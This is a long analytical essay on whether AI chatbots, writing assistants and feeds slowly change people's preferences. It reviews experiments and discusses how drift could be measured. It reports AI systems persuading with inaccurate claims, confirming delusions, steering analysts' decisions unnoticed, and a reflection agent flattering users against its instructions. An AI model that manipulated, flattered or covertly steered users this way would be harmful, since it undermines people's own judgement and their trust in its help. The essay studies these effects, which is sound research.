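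Relative to the control group, members of the public acting as persuaders moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and AI systems by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

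The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

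The fourth experiment measured behaviour, though only with small sums. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 7 pence.

Then, in September 2026, the researchers asked everyone again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people answered, typically ten months after their conversation.

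| Persuader | Effect on the day | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero |

After four and a half months, the effect on donations had also disappeared or was too small to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and fewer people took part in it. But those who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person.

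A persuasion effect measured on the same day is therefore weak evidence of lasting drift. People who have just read 37 claims still have them in mind and haven't yet heard a reply. Over the following months, they forget some of the claims, talk to people who disagree and go back to their usual sources. Treating the first measurement as the lasting effect would have overstated it by a factor of nearly seven.

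The remaining 1.9 points still matter, because drift consists of steps of about that size. Whether such steps add up depends on how the effect faded, which can't be determined from two measurements. The effect may have shrunk by the same proportion every month, toward zero, or most of it may have disappeared within weeks, leaving a lasting 1.9 points.

Suppose someone has one such conversation a year on the same policy, each with the same immediate effect. If the effect keeps fading steadily, what remains from past conversations when each new one begins stays at about 1.4 points. If each conversation instead moves her 1.9 points permanently, she has moved 19 points after ten years. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, conjecture that repeated conversations produce a gradual shift that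 users fail to notice, but they offer a research framework rather than measurements.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Most people who talk to a chatbot do so more than once, so Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same model using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either their personal life or UK policy.

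The researchers wanted to know whether liking, the pleasure people get from something, would diverge from wanting, the urge to have more of it. In addiction, a person can crave what he no longer enjoys.

The warm versions became less appealing with use, as one might expect of a novelty. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on.

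Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through attachment, by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Users of the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warm ones. At the end, users of a warm version were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than users of a cold one, after adjusting for their inclination at the start.

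So wanting and liking moved in opposite directions, but by modest amounts, and the evidence for wanting is less direct than it seems. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad that something is ending without wanting more of it. When Kirk and colleagues gave people the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye, 44 per cent took it, but on average the warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

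The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends. For 23.0 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency. This figure includes users of the cold versions, so it is not the share of people whom warm chatbots made dependent. The researchers estimate that warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people who used them, or about 4 in 100. Most people with this pattern would presumably have shown it with a colder chatbot too. For people who had a warm chatbot and also talked about personal matters, the estimate was one additional case for every 11.

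Talking to a warm chatbot didn't improve people's mental health or make them less lonely. They felt better straight after a conversation, but this effect faded. Those who talked about their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy. A comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people, who had only one conversation and answered questions a month later, suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than did harm. People who discussed policy daily had better emotional health than that group, while people who discussed their feelings daily had about the same. But participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

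The same weakness affects the claim that attachment needs repetition. A month of daily conversations increased people's interest in AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. But the daily users answered at the end of their month of conversations, while the single-conversation group answered a month after their chat. The daily users' interest might also have faded after a month without the chatbot.

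Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked with a moderately warm chatbot rather than the warmest one. This limits how far a company could push people by making its chatbot warmer. That limit may not be very reassuring, because Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were getting warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified chatbot to the warmth at which attachment peaked.

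### What people do with chatbots when nobody is running a trial

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had AI models rate 1.5 million conversations that users had with the chatbot Claude during a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers were looking for what they call potential disempowerment, where a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead her to hand over decisions that ought to reflect her own values.

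Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might for example confirm a delusion, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

Users' habit of delegating to the chatbot stands out. Some asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and came back for the next message. Others asked repeatedly whether they or someone else was in the wrong and accepted the chatbot's verdict. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had written and regretting it. The researchers' summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me". In another 0.048 per cent, users seemed to have adopted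 a false belief, and most of them showed no regret.

But the analysis has no comparison group and treats each conversation separately, so it can't show that the chatbot moved anyone. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years before he opened the app. The analysis may also miss people the chatbot did move, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They can't tell whether the chatbot changed, its users changed, or different people began to leave ratings.

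Real users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. Training a chatbot on those ratings alone would therefore reward such conversations, which is the kind of incentive Williams and colleagues studied with simulated users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Selecting answers by its scores didn't much change how common disempowering ones were.

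### Did anyone's tastes change?

The evidence is strongest for changes in opinion, at least in the short run. The X experiment also provides good evidence that people formed a habit of following certain accounts. Attachment grew over four weeks of daily use. Changes in taste are harder to establish, because in each experiment a change in beliefs or options could explain much of the result.

The persuasive chatbots worked by supplying claims, and the number of claims predicted how far people moved. That looks like a change in beliefs. On X, people came to rank inflation, immigration and crime as higher priorities, but this may also come from a change in beliefs, since someone who reads about crime every day may just think there is more of it. Following new accounts doesn't show a new taste either, because people who had used the chronological feed may never have come across those accounts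 before.

The increased interest in AI companionship is a better candidate. It concerns something people could do after the study, so it partly passes Bowles's test for effects outside the institution that caused them. Yet users of the warm versions also became more likely to believe that AI systems are conscious. If Ana thinks there is someone there to talk to, she may want to talk more without valuing company any more than before. At the end of the month, people also still found the warm versions slightly more engaging than the cold ones, so some may only have learned that they enjoy this kind of conversation.

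None of these experiments tested what people chose after their beliefs were corrected and their old options restored. Without that test, the experiments can show that a chatbot changed what people wanted to do, but not whether it changed their tastes.

### Seven weeks and three years

Ana's case covers about three years, whereas the X experiment lasted seven weeks and the daily conversations in Kirk and colleagues' study continued for four weeks. A null result over a few weeks rules out large, fast effects but not slow ones.

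Suppose a feed moves people by 0.01 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks, they would have moved 0.07. The experiment that switched on X's algorithm had a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, so researchers who found a shift of 0.07 there would have reported no detectable effect. At the same rate, the shift would reach 1.56 standard deviations after three years. Someone who started in the middle of the population would end up beyond about 94 per cent of it.

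But a pessimist could use this argument to dismiss any null result, so it matters whether the shift would keep growing. Kirk and colleagues found that how far people saw their chatbot as a friend rather than a tool stopped changing within the first week. The effect of a persuasive conversation mostly faded. If the same feed pushes people by 0.01 standard deviations a week but they lose 5 per cent of the accumulated shift each week, they never get further than 0.2 standard deviations from where they began. After seven weeks they have moved 0.06, while people who lose nothing have moved 0.07. Hardly any experiment of this size could tell those two groups apart, although after three years the people who lose nothing have moved nearly eight times as far.

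## Whether a person can notice their own preferences changing

Ana has no survey answers from three years ago and no comparison group. If she wonders whether three years of clips have changed what she wants, she has to compare what she wants now with what she remembers wanting. A sceptic can argue that this comparison is bound to mislead her:

1. To notice that a preference has changed, a person must compare the present one with the past one.
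2. She has no direct access to the past one, so she has to remember it.
3. People partly rebuild such memories from what they want now.
4. So the past preference seems closer to the present one than it was, and the change looks smaller than it is.
5. The standard by which she decides whether a change is worth noticing may have moved too.

How bad this is depends on how much of the memory she rebuilds. Suppose Ana's liking for woodworking was 80 on a 100-point scale when she subscribed and is 30 now. If a fraction r of her memory comes from her present liking and the rest from the past, then

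perceived change = (1 − r) × actual change

With r at 0.2, she remembers a liking of 70 and sees a drop of 40 points, which is hard to miss. With r at 0.9, she remembers 35 and sees a drop of only 5 points, which could just be a bad week. The change is completely hidden from her only if r is 1, so the argument shows that a change has to be larger before she notices it, not that noticing is impossible. Slow changes are probably the hardest to notice, because she has more gaps in her memory to fill after three years than after three days.

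The standard by which people judge their habits can also change, and a perfect memory wouldn't solve that problem. Ana may remember accurately that she used to watch half an hour of clips and now watches two hours. But if she once called spending an evening that way wasteful and now calls it restful, the increase won't seem important to her.

The sceptic also leaves out that Ana has evidence besides her memory. There may be half a bookcase in her garage.

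### Noticing the change and noticing the cause

Ana could fail to notice that she has changed, or notice and be wrong about why. She might say she lost interest in woodworking because she got older when the real cause was the service, or blame the service when the real cause was her new job.

Mistakes about what caused a change are harder to avoid than mistakes about whether it happened. Ana could learn from better records what she used to like, but the cause depends on her baseline, which she can't discover by introspection. Experiments on self-knowledge often test either whether people notice changes or whether they can identify causes, not both, so evidence that people get causes wrong doesn't show that they miss the changes.

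Bem and McConnell (1970) tested whether people remember their opinions changing. They asked students for their opinion on a university policy question and later had them write an essay against that opinion. Students whose opinions had changed tended to remember having held the new opinion all along. The experimenters could see the mistake because they had kept the original answers. This supports the premise that people rebuild past attitudes from present ones. But the study covered only one question, and the students may have cared less about it than Ana did about her bookcase.

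Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found that people expect to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older say they changed over the last ten. The reports of past change rely on memory, which could bias the comparison in either direction. If people reconstruct the past from the present, they report too little change, and the true gap is wider than the study suggests. If they like to tell stories about how much they have grown, they report too much, and the true gap is narrower. The most direct test would be to ask people for a forecast and go back to the same people ten years later.

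People in this study did report that their tastes had changed, which is a difficulty for the sceptic. They noticed at least some of the change but did not expect more. If Ana likewise assumes, on the day she subscribes, that she will want in three years what she wants today, she has no reason to set herself a limit, as Quinn advised the self-torturer to do.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

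The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall tested whether people know what they have just chosen. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

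If people can give sincere reasons for a choice they never made, the reasons they give can't be a reliable report of what caused their choices. Ana may be right that she watches clips because they relax her, but she would probably have some explanation even if that weren't the cause.

In follow-up work, the group secretly altered people's answers to political questions. When people accepted the altered answers and argued for them, their opinions then moved toward those answers, and some of the shift remained a week later. So a false belief about what one prefers can help produce that preference. A video service that puts "because you love comedy" above a row of clips might have a slightly similar effect, though these experiments didn't test that.

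People had little reason to care for long about most of the faces and opinions in these studies, and a week is much shorter than three years. It would be much harder to convince Ana that she had never wanted a bookcase.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A writing assistant is closer to the sleight of hand than a feed is, because it supplies words that a person then adopts. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text in favor of social media, and others had one that suggested text against it. Which assistant people had affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 separate judges, and their answers to a later survey about social media. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), which reviews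 this research, opinionated assistants often have this effect without users noticing.

In later experiments, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested whether people who learn about the influence of biased suggestions can discount it. Most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people before they wrote, or telling them about the bias afterwards, didn't remove the effect on their attitudes. Even an accurate explanation may therefore come too late to undo the change, because the person has already read the arguments and perhaps written some of her own.

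People who notice a change may still accept it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which were which. With AI help, the writers came across as more opinionated, competent and positive. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text when the researchers made them aware of what it did.

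The writers may have had good reasons to accept the distorted text, since it is useful to sound competent. The study also measured how people's opinions looked to others, not whether the opinions changed. But when Röttger and colleagues trained systems to reduce the distortions that writers disliked, people were less willing to accept the resulting text. A company that judged its systems by how often people accepted their text would therefore keep the distortions, even if every writer knew about them.

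### Fifty analysts and a coin

The psychological experiments used students, faces and short posts. Professionals might be more aware of what influences them when they do their own work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent can write the code and do the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption on 50 analysts trained to work out causes from data. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. In doing this, they made four decisions with no single right answer, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and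 whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to large producers.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know about the coin. If the agent had no influence, the analyst would choose the option it favoured about half the time.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
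|---|---|
| Analytical decisions that matched the agent's side | 86% |
| Analysts who had taken a side and switched after the agent argued for the other | 60% |
| Analysts who had taken a side and switched although the agent agreed with them | 6% |
| Analysts who repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices | 77% |
| Analysts who mentioned the agent in any of those answers | 15% |
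| Analysts who called the final recommendation more their own than the agent's | 52% |

The 86 per cent agreement would arise if the agent settled 72 of every 100 decisions and the analysts made the other 28 on their own, matching the agent by chance in 14 of them.

The analysts in the study recalled most of their decisions accurately, and only about half called the recommendation more their own than the agent's. These findings are weaker than the claim in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, that most people would switch to the AI's choice in this way and then convince themselves that nothing had swayed them. Someone can call a recommendation more their own and still accept that the agent influenced it.

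They may even have been partly right, because the agent had less effect on the final recommendation than on the earlier decisions. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. That difference fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis. It was just significant in a simpler analysis, as TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, though both analyses used a one-sided test, the more lenient kind. However, the earlier decisions affected the numbers used to make the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

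People may also leave the agent out of a justification even though they know it influenced them. If a colleague persuades you to measure yield per hectare and your boss asks why you did, you will probably give reasons for using that measure rather than mention your colleague. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, says that the analysts passed off the agent's reasoning as their own "apparently completely unconsciously", but the study can't show whether they forgot where an argument came from or found it convincing and saw no need to credit it. Herdağdelen and colleagues themselves leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. Six participants correctly guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, although none suspected that a coin was involved.

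The sceptic's best evidence is that analysts who considered the recommendation their own had followed the agent about as much as those who credited it with the leading role, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that those who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as everyone else. If so, a person cannot tell from her sense of ownership or her confidence whether something has led her. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

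The effect is probably smaller in ordinary work than these numbers suggest. The researchers made the agent's preferences strong so they could measure their effect. The analysts knew about statistics but not about running a farm, so they had little reason to resist a good argument about yields. Both options were also defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent wasn't making a mistake.

The study also concerns choices rather than preferences. Analysts with an agent typically finished in 65 minutes. To show that the agent changed their preferences, someone would have to give them another dataset a month later, without the agent, and see whether they still measured yield per hectare.

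### Regret, friends and time away

Someone more optimistic can accept all these findings and reply that, besides introspection, people can learn of a change in their preferences through its consequences or through other people.

Regret is the most familiar signal. The Mainstream (2026) reports that in Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude, users often viewed potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at first but rated them poorly after acting on the advice. But a person regrets actions that conflict with values she still holds, so she won't regret an action that fits her changed values. Similarly, most of the users in that study who seemed to have adopted a false belief showed no regret.

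Friends have an advantage here because they don't share Ana's present tastes and don't have to reconstruct her past from them. A friend who helped her choose a chisel may ask what became of it. But friends see only her behaviour, so they can tell that she has stopped talking about joints but not whether she stopped caring or ran out of time. They may also be changing in the same direction, especially if they use the same service. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest that one person's AI-supported certainty about politics could lower the standard of evidence for a whole household, including members who never use the technology. If this conjecture is right, friends who live elsewhere and don't use the service would be best placed to notice a change.

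Taking a break is another check, one that changes the conditions instead of relying on anyone's memory. If Ana is back in the workshop after a month without clips, the service was probably keeping her away through habit or convenience. If she returns to the clips, the result is harder to interpret, because she may just have had nothing else planned for the month.

The effect of a break also depends on what a person takes a break from. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization in one experiment, while turning off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes. But these results come from comparing groups. A participant whose hostility to the other party fell slightly during the break may not have noticed, so a break can undo a change without making the person aware of it.

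### Written records and guided reflection

A diary avoids the sceptic's premise about memory more directly. If Ana writes down on her first day what she hopes to do with her evenings, she can read it in three years, even if she remembers it differently by then. Bem and McConnell's experiment is some evidence that this could work, since comparing the students' original answers with their later ones revealed a change the students did not remember. But the experimenters made that comparison, and the students had no reason to make it themselves.

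A diary also can't correct for changes in the standards Ana uses to judge it. She may read her old entry and conclude that she used to have silly ideas about woodworking. The diary also records only what she thought worth writing down. On the first day she might fill a page with plans for the bookcase without mentioning how long she could sit with a novel, because it hadn't occurred to her that this could change.

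Some people now use a chatbot for this kind of reflection. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) examines a randomised trial that compared a career-reflection agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the same programme as a plain journaling survey. People who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them than people who used the survey.

To find out why, Harari coded all 17,930 conversation turns from the trial's two studies. The agent had been instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The worse outcome was associated with its habit of pressing people to decide. In the survey, people faced each decision once, but the agent asked again when they hesitated. The people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful.

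The causation in that last result may partly run the other way, because people who already had doubts would hesitate more and so hear the question more often. The comparison between the agent and the survey doesn't have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Extra doubt isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who discovers that she never wanted to be a lawyer has learned something useful. But the trial shows that a tool for examining one's preferences can change them, and a person who used the agent would have had trouble telling the doubts it uncovered from the doubts it caused, so a notebook is the safer choice for Ana.

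### Teaching people to watch themselves

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose training people in metacognition, the ability to monitor their own thinking and act on what they notice. They worry that this ability developed for slower settings, where other people's disagreement and doubt provided regular feedback. A chatbot that agrees readily and writes fluently removes much of that feedback, so people can become more confident without learning anything new.

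They suggest four moments when a simple habit could help. Before starting, a person asks what role the system is playing, such as tool, adviser or friend, and consults an independent source if the decision has real consequences. During the conversation, she asks for the strongest counterargument. Over repeated conversations, she watches for signs of drift, such as asking the same question in new words, repeatedly meeting the same framing, or becoming steadily more certain. Before acting, she checks independently and, if the stakes are high, waits.

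Only the third habit addresses slow change, and it is designed for inquiry. It might help a man who has asked about the same medical theory in twenty slightly different ways. It would help Ana less, because she isn't asking her feed questions or becoming more certain of anything. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues don't report a trial showing that people who learn these habits drift less.

These habits may be hard to use. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. Some saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. They admitted ignorance much less often, and their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only a little. The questions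 were about facts rather than tastes, but the results suggest that someone who waits until she feels unsure before checking may never check. The advice to treat growing certainty as a warning suits this problem better, if people can follow it while feeling certain.

Turner more modestly proposes that analysts instruct an AI agent to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent person might decide differently. Before putting his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. This could catch influence at the moment of decision, when it is still easy to correct. But being able to explain a choice is weak evidence that the choice is one's own. People in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had never made, and most of Anthropic's analysts could justify theirs with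 arguments the agent had given them.

It would help more to write down a preference before seeing what the system recommends. An analyst who did this might still switch, as Anthropic's participants did in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, but he would know that he had and when. Before opening the app, Ana could write down what she means to watch. For the first few months, she could see from her notes how often she meant to watch a lesson but watched clips instead. By the third year she might be writing "clips" every evening, so to notice the change she would have to compare that entry with the first page rather than with yesterday's.

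## Whether researchers can measure slow drift

Researchers can survey thousands of people on the day they subscribe and again three years later, so nobody has to remember what they used to prefer. But researchers can't observe preferences directly and have to infer them from what people do and say. They also need a baseline, which is hard to find once nearly everyone uses the technology.

### The same behaviour fits different wants

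Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that nobody can work out what a person wants from her behaviour alone, even with a complete record of it. In their model, a reward function, R, gives the value she places on each action in each situation. A planner, p, which includes her biases and mistakes, turns those values into behaviour. Researchers see only the behaviour, π = p(R), and want to recover R.

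For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from that R. One such planner produces the observed behaviour whatever R is. If Ana watches clips every evening, she may like clips and be good at getting what she likes. Or she may hate clips and always choose what she hates most, or want nothing and watch by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so we can't tell which is right by watching her for longer.

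Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation, as scientists normally would, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both p and R. "She wants whatever she does" is about as short as explanations get. A realistic account has to describe her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Any realistic account also has an opposite of about the same length, in which her values are reversed and she pursues the worst outcome by those values. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic accounts are always longer than ones like "She wants whatever she does", but the argument about opposites doesn't depend on that.

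People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think they can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. So researchers can learn about Ana's tastes, but they have to assume something about how she chooses, and they may get it wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no simple model fully captures how people's preferences lead to behaviour, so any model researchers use may mislead them.

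Researchers can detect drift with a weaker assumption, which is that Ana's way of choosing hasn't changed. If she then behaves differently in the same situations, her wants must have changed. Researchers don't need to know what her biases are, as long as they stay constant. But they may not stay constant over three years. She may be more tired in the evenings, or have got used to watching whatever plays next. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between options can't separate what people value from what they pay attention to and what they pick by default, and that more data of the same kind doesn't help.

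### What extra information can recover

Researchers can infer someone's beliefs from her choices if they know what she wants, or infer what she wants if they know her beliefs. A tennis player wants to win the point, so his serves show where he thinks his opponent is weak. Commuters know their roads fairly well, so their routes reveal a lot about their preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. Ana's evenings are harder to interpret because nobody knows for certain what she wants from them or what she expects a lesson to do for her.

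Sometimes a different kind of choice reveals what people want even if their beliefs are wrong. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two people want a robot to reach the same place, but only one of them believes it can move through walls. They make different choices between incomplete routes because each judges a route partly by how promising its end point looks. An algorithm that takes this into account recovers the same goal from both. However, the robot has only one destination, so the example is much simpler than the choices a person makes during an evening at home.

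Researchers can also intervene. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study people who misperceive their own experience. Suppose Ana enjoys 40 per cent of clips but wrongly believes she enjoys half of the rest, so she thinks she enjoys 70 per cent. She will make the same choices as an unbiased viewer who enjoys 70 per cent. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only their choices can never tell the two viewers apart.

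Confirmation bias is easier to detect, because it makes people overlook disappointments more often the more confident they are. If the service deliberately showed a long run of dull clips, an unbiased viewer would learn to avoid them, while a strongly biased one would keep watching. However, the proof concerns idealised choosers, and the test detects the bias, not what people like. Running it would also make the service less enjoyable for viewers.

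Researchers could also look at how a person reached a decision. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. She calls in both cases, but an observer who knew her reasoning could tell which she wanted.

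In practice, researchers have to ask people for their reasons. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that the answers are useful evidence but are rarely conclusive on their own. Franklin and colleagues add that people may report their preferences dishonestly, and that recommender systems have widely stopped using ratings because past behaviour is a better predictor of what users will do. As a result, the largest records of people's preferences consist mostly of behaviour, from which researchers can't separate what people want from what they believe or do out of habit.

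Putting the lessons back on Ana's first screen, giving her full information, and seeing what she chooses is still the best test. However, researchers would have to assume that she believed what they told her.

### Does a seven still mean seven?

Surveys have a different problem, which researchers call response shift. People's answers change, or fail to change, because they have reinterpreted the question. Suppose Ana rates her patience at 7 out of 10 on the day she subscribes and at 7 again three years later. She may be as patient as before, or she may have become less patient while her standard for patience also fell, perhaps because everyone she knows now gives up on films after twenty minutes.

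The retrospective "then-test" is meant to put both answers on the same scale. After three years, researchers ask Ana to use her present standards to rate how patient she is now and how patient she was at the start. Suppose she answers 7 for now and 9 for then. She has lost 2 points of patience by her present standards. She had rated herself 7 at the start, so the difference between that 7 and the 9 she now gives for the same period estimates how far her scale has moved.

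But the then-test relies on her memory, which the first survey was supposed to make unnecessary. If half of what she remembers about her patience comes from how patient she is now, she will say 8 instead of 9, and researchers will miss half the drop. She may also have read that short clips ruin people's attention, and overstate the drop by saying 10. Researchers can't tell from the number alone whether her scale moved or her memory is wrong.

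Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking people to rate the same fictional person both times, such as a man who stops reading a novel after ten pages. If Ana gives him a 3 for patience at first and a 5 three years later, her scale has probably moved by about 2 points. This assumes that she judges strangers and herself by the same standard. Researchers could also time how long people keep reading a slow story. This avoids the rating scale, but researchers would again have to work out why someone stopped.

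Response shift is a nuisance, but it can also support one premise of the argument from small steps, that people's standards move. If Ana's rating of the fictional man rises by 2 points, that is some evidence for the premise, even if her own patience hasn't changed.

Asking a question can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when researchers describe it by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the odds are the same. They conclude that measuring a preference is an intervention. Participants in a long study may start to think about their evenings because researchers ask about them every year. This matters less if a comparison group answers the same questions in the same order, since the questions should then affect both groups about equally.

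### How many people it takes

Suppose a service moves its users' tastes by 0.01 standard deviations a month compared with non-users. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, called 80 per cent power, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. With n people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. The real difference, d, has to be about 2.8 times that size, made up of 1.96 to limit false alarms and 0.84 to reach the desired power. This gives

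n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The table shows how many people this requires. Its last column is based on a hypothetical study that starts with 10,000 non-users, where 30 per cent of the remaining non-users join the service each year.

| Time since users joined | Total drift, in standard deviations | People needed in each group | Non-users left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.01 | 157,000 | 9,707 |
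| 1 year | 0.12 | 1,090 | 7,000 |
| 3 years | 0.36 | 121 | 3,430 |
| 10 years | 1.20 | 11 | 282 |

The number of people needed to detect a drift is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If the drift continued at the same pace, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it after a month, but only about 11 after ten years. If it levelled off after a year, they would still need about 1,090 people in each group in the tenth year.

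Researchers also need to survey more people if their questions are imprecise. If half of the variation in answers is noise, they need twice as many. Surveying the same people beforehand cuts the number needed by about half if the earlier answers correlate with the later ones at 0.7. That correlation would probably be lower after ten years, so the earlier survey would help less.

### Who is left to compare with?

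In the tenth year, 282 non-users remain, far more than the 11 that researchers need. But these people have turned the service down for ten years while almost everyone around them joined. They may be older or poorer than users, or may dislike new things.

Researchers can use a survey taken before anyone joined the service to correct for the differences people started with, but not for tastes that would have moved in different directions anyway. Suppose the remaining non-users would have drifted by 0.005 standard deviations a month in the opposite direction even without the service. After ten years the groups would have moved 1.8 standard deviations apart, and researchers would attribute all of it to the service, although it caused only 1.2. A larger sample would make their estimate more precise without correcting this error.

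One solution is a *staggered rollout*, in which a product reaches different towns at different times, ideally in random order. Researchers can then compare towns that have the product with towns still waiting for it. People in the waiting towns haven't refused the product, so they are a better comparison group than people who chose not to use it. However, the comparison ends when the last town gets the product, so a two-year rollout can reveal at most two years of drift.

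In a *long-term holdout*, a company withholds a new feature from a random group of users for years and compares them with all its other users. Because the comparison group is so large, the holdout needs only about half as many people as the table shows, roughly 78,500 to detect one month of drift and 550 to detect a year of it. A service with 100 million users could hold out that many without much difficulty. But outsiders can't run this experiment, and the company would have to ask people about their preferences instead of just counting clicks. If it withheld only a new feature, it also couldn't detect effects that the rest of the service had on both groups.

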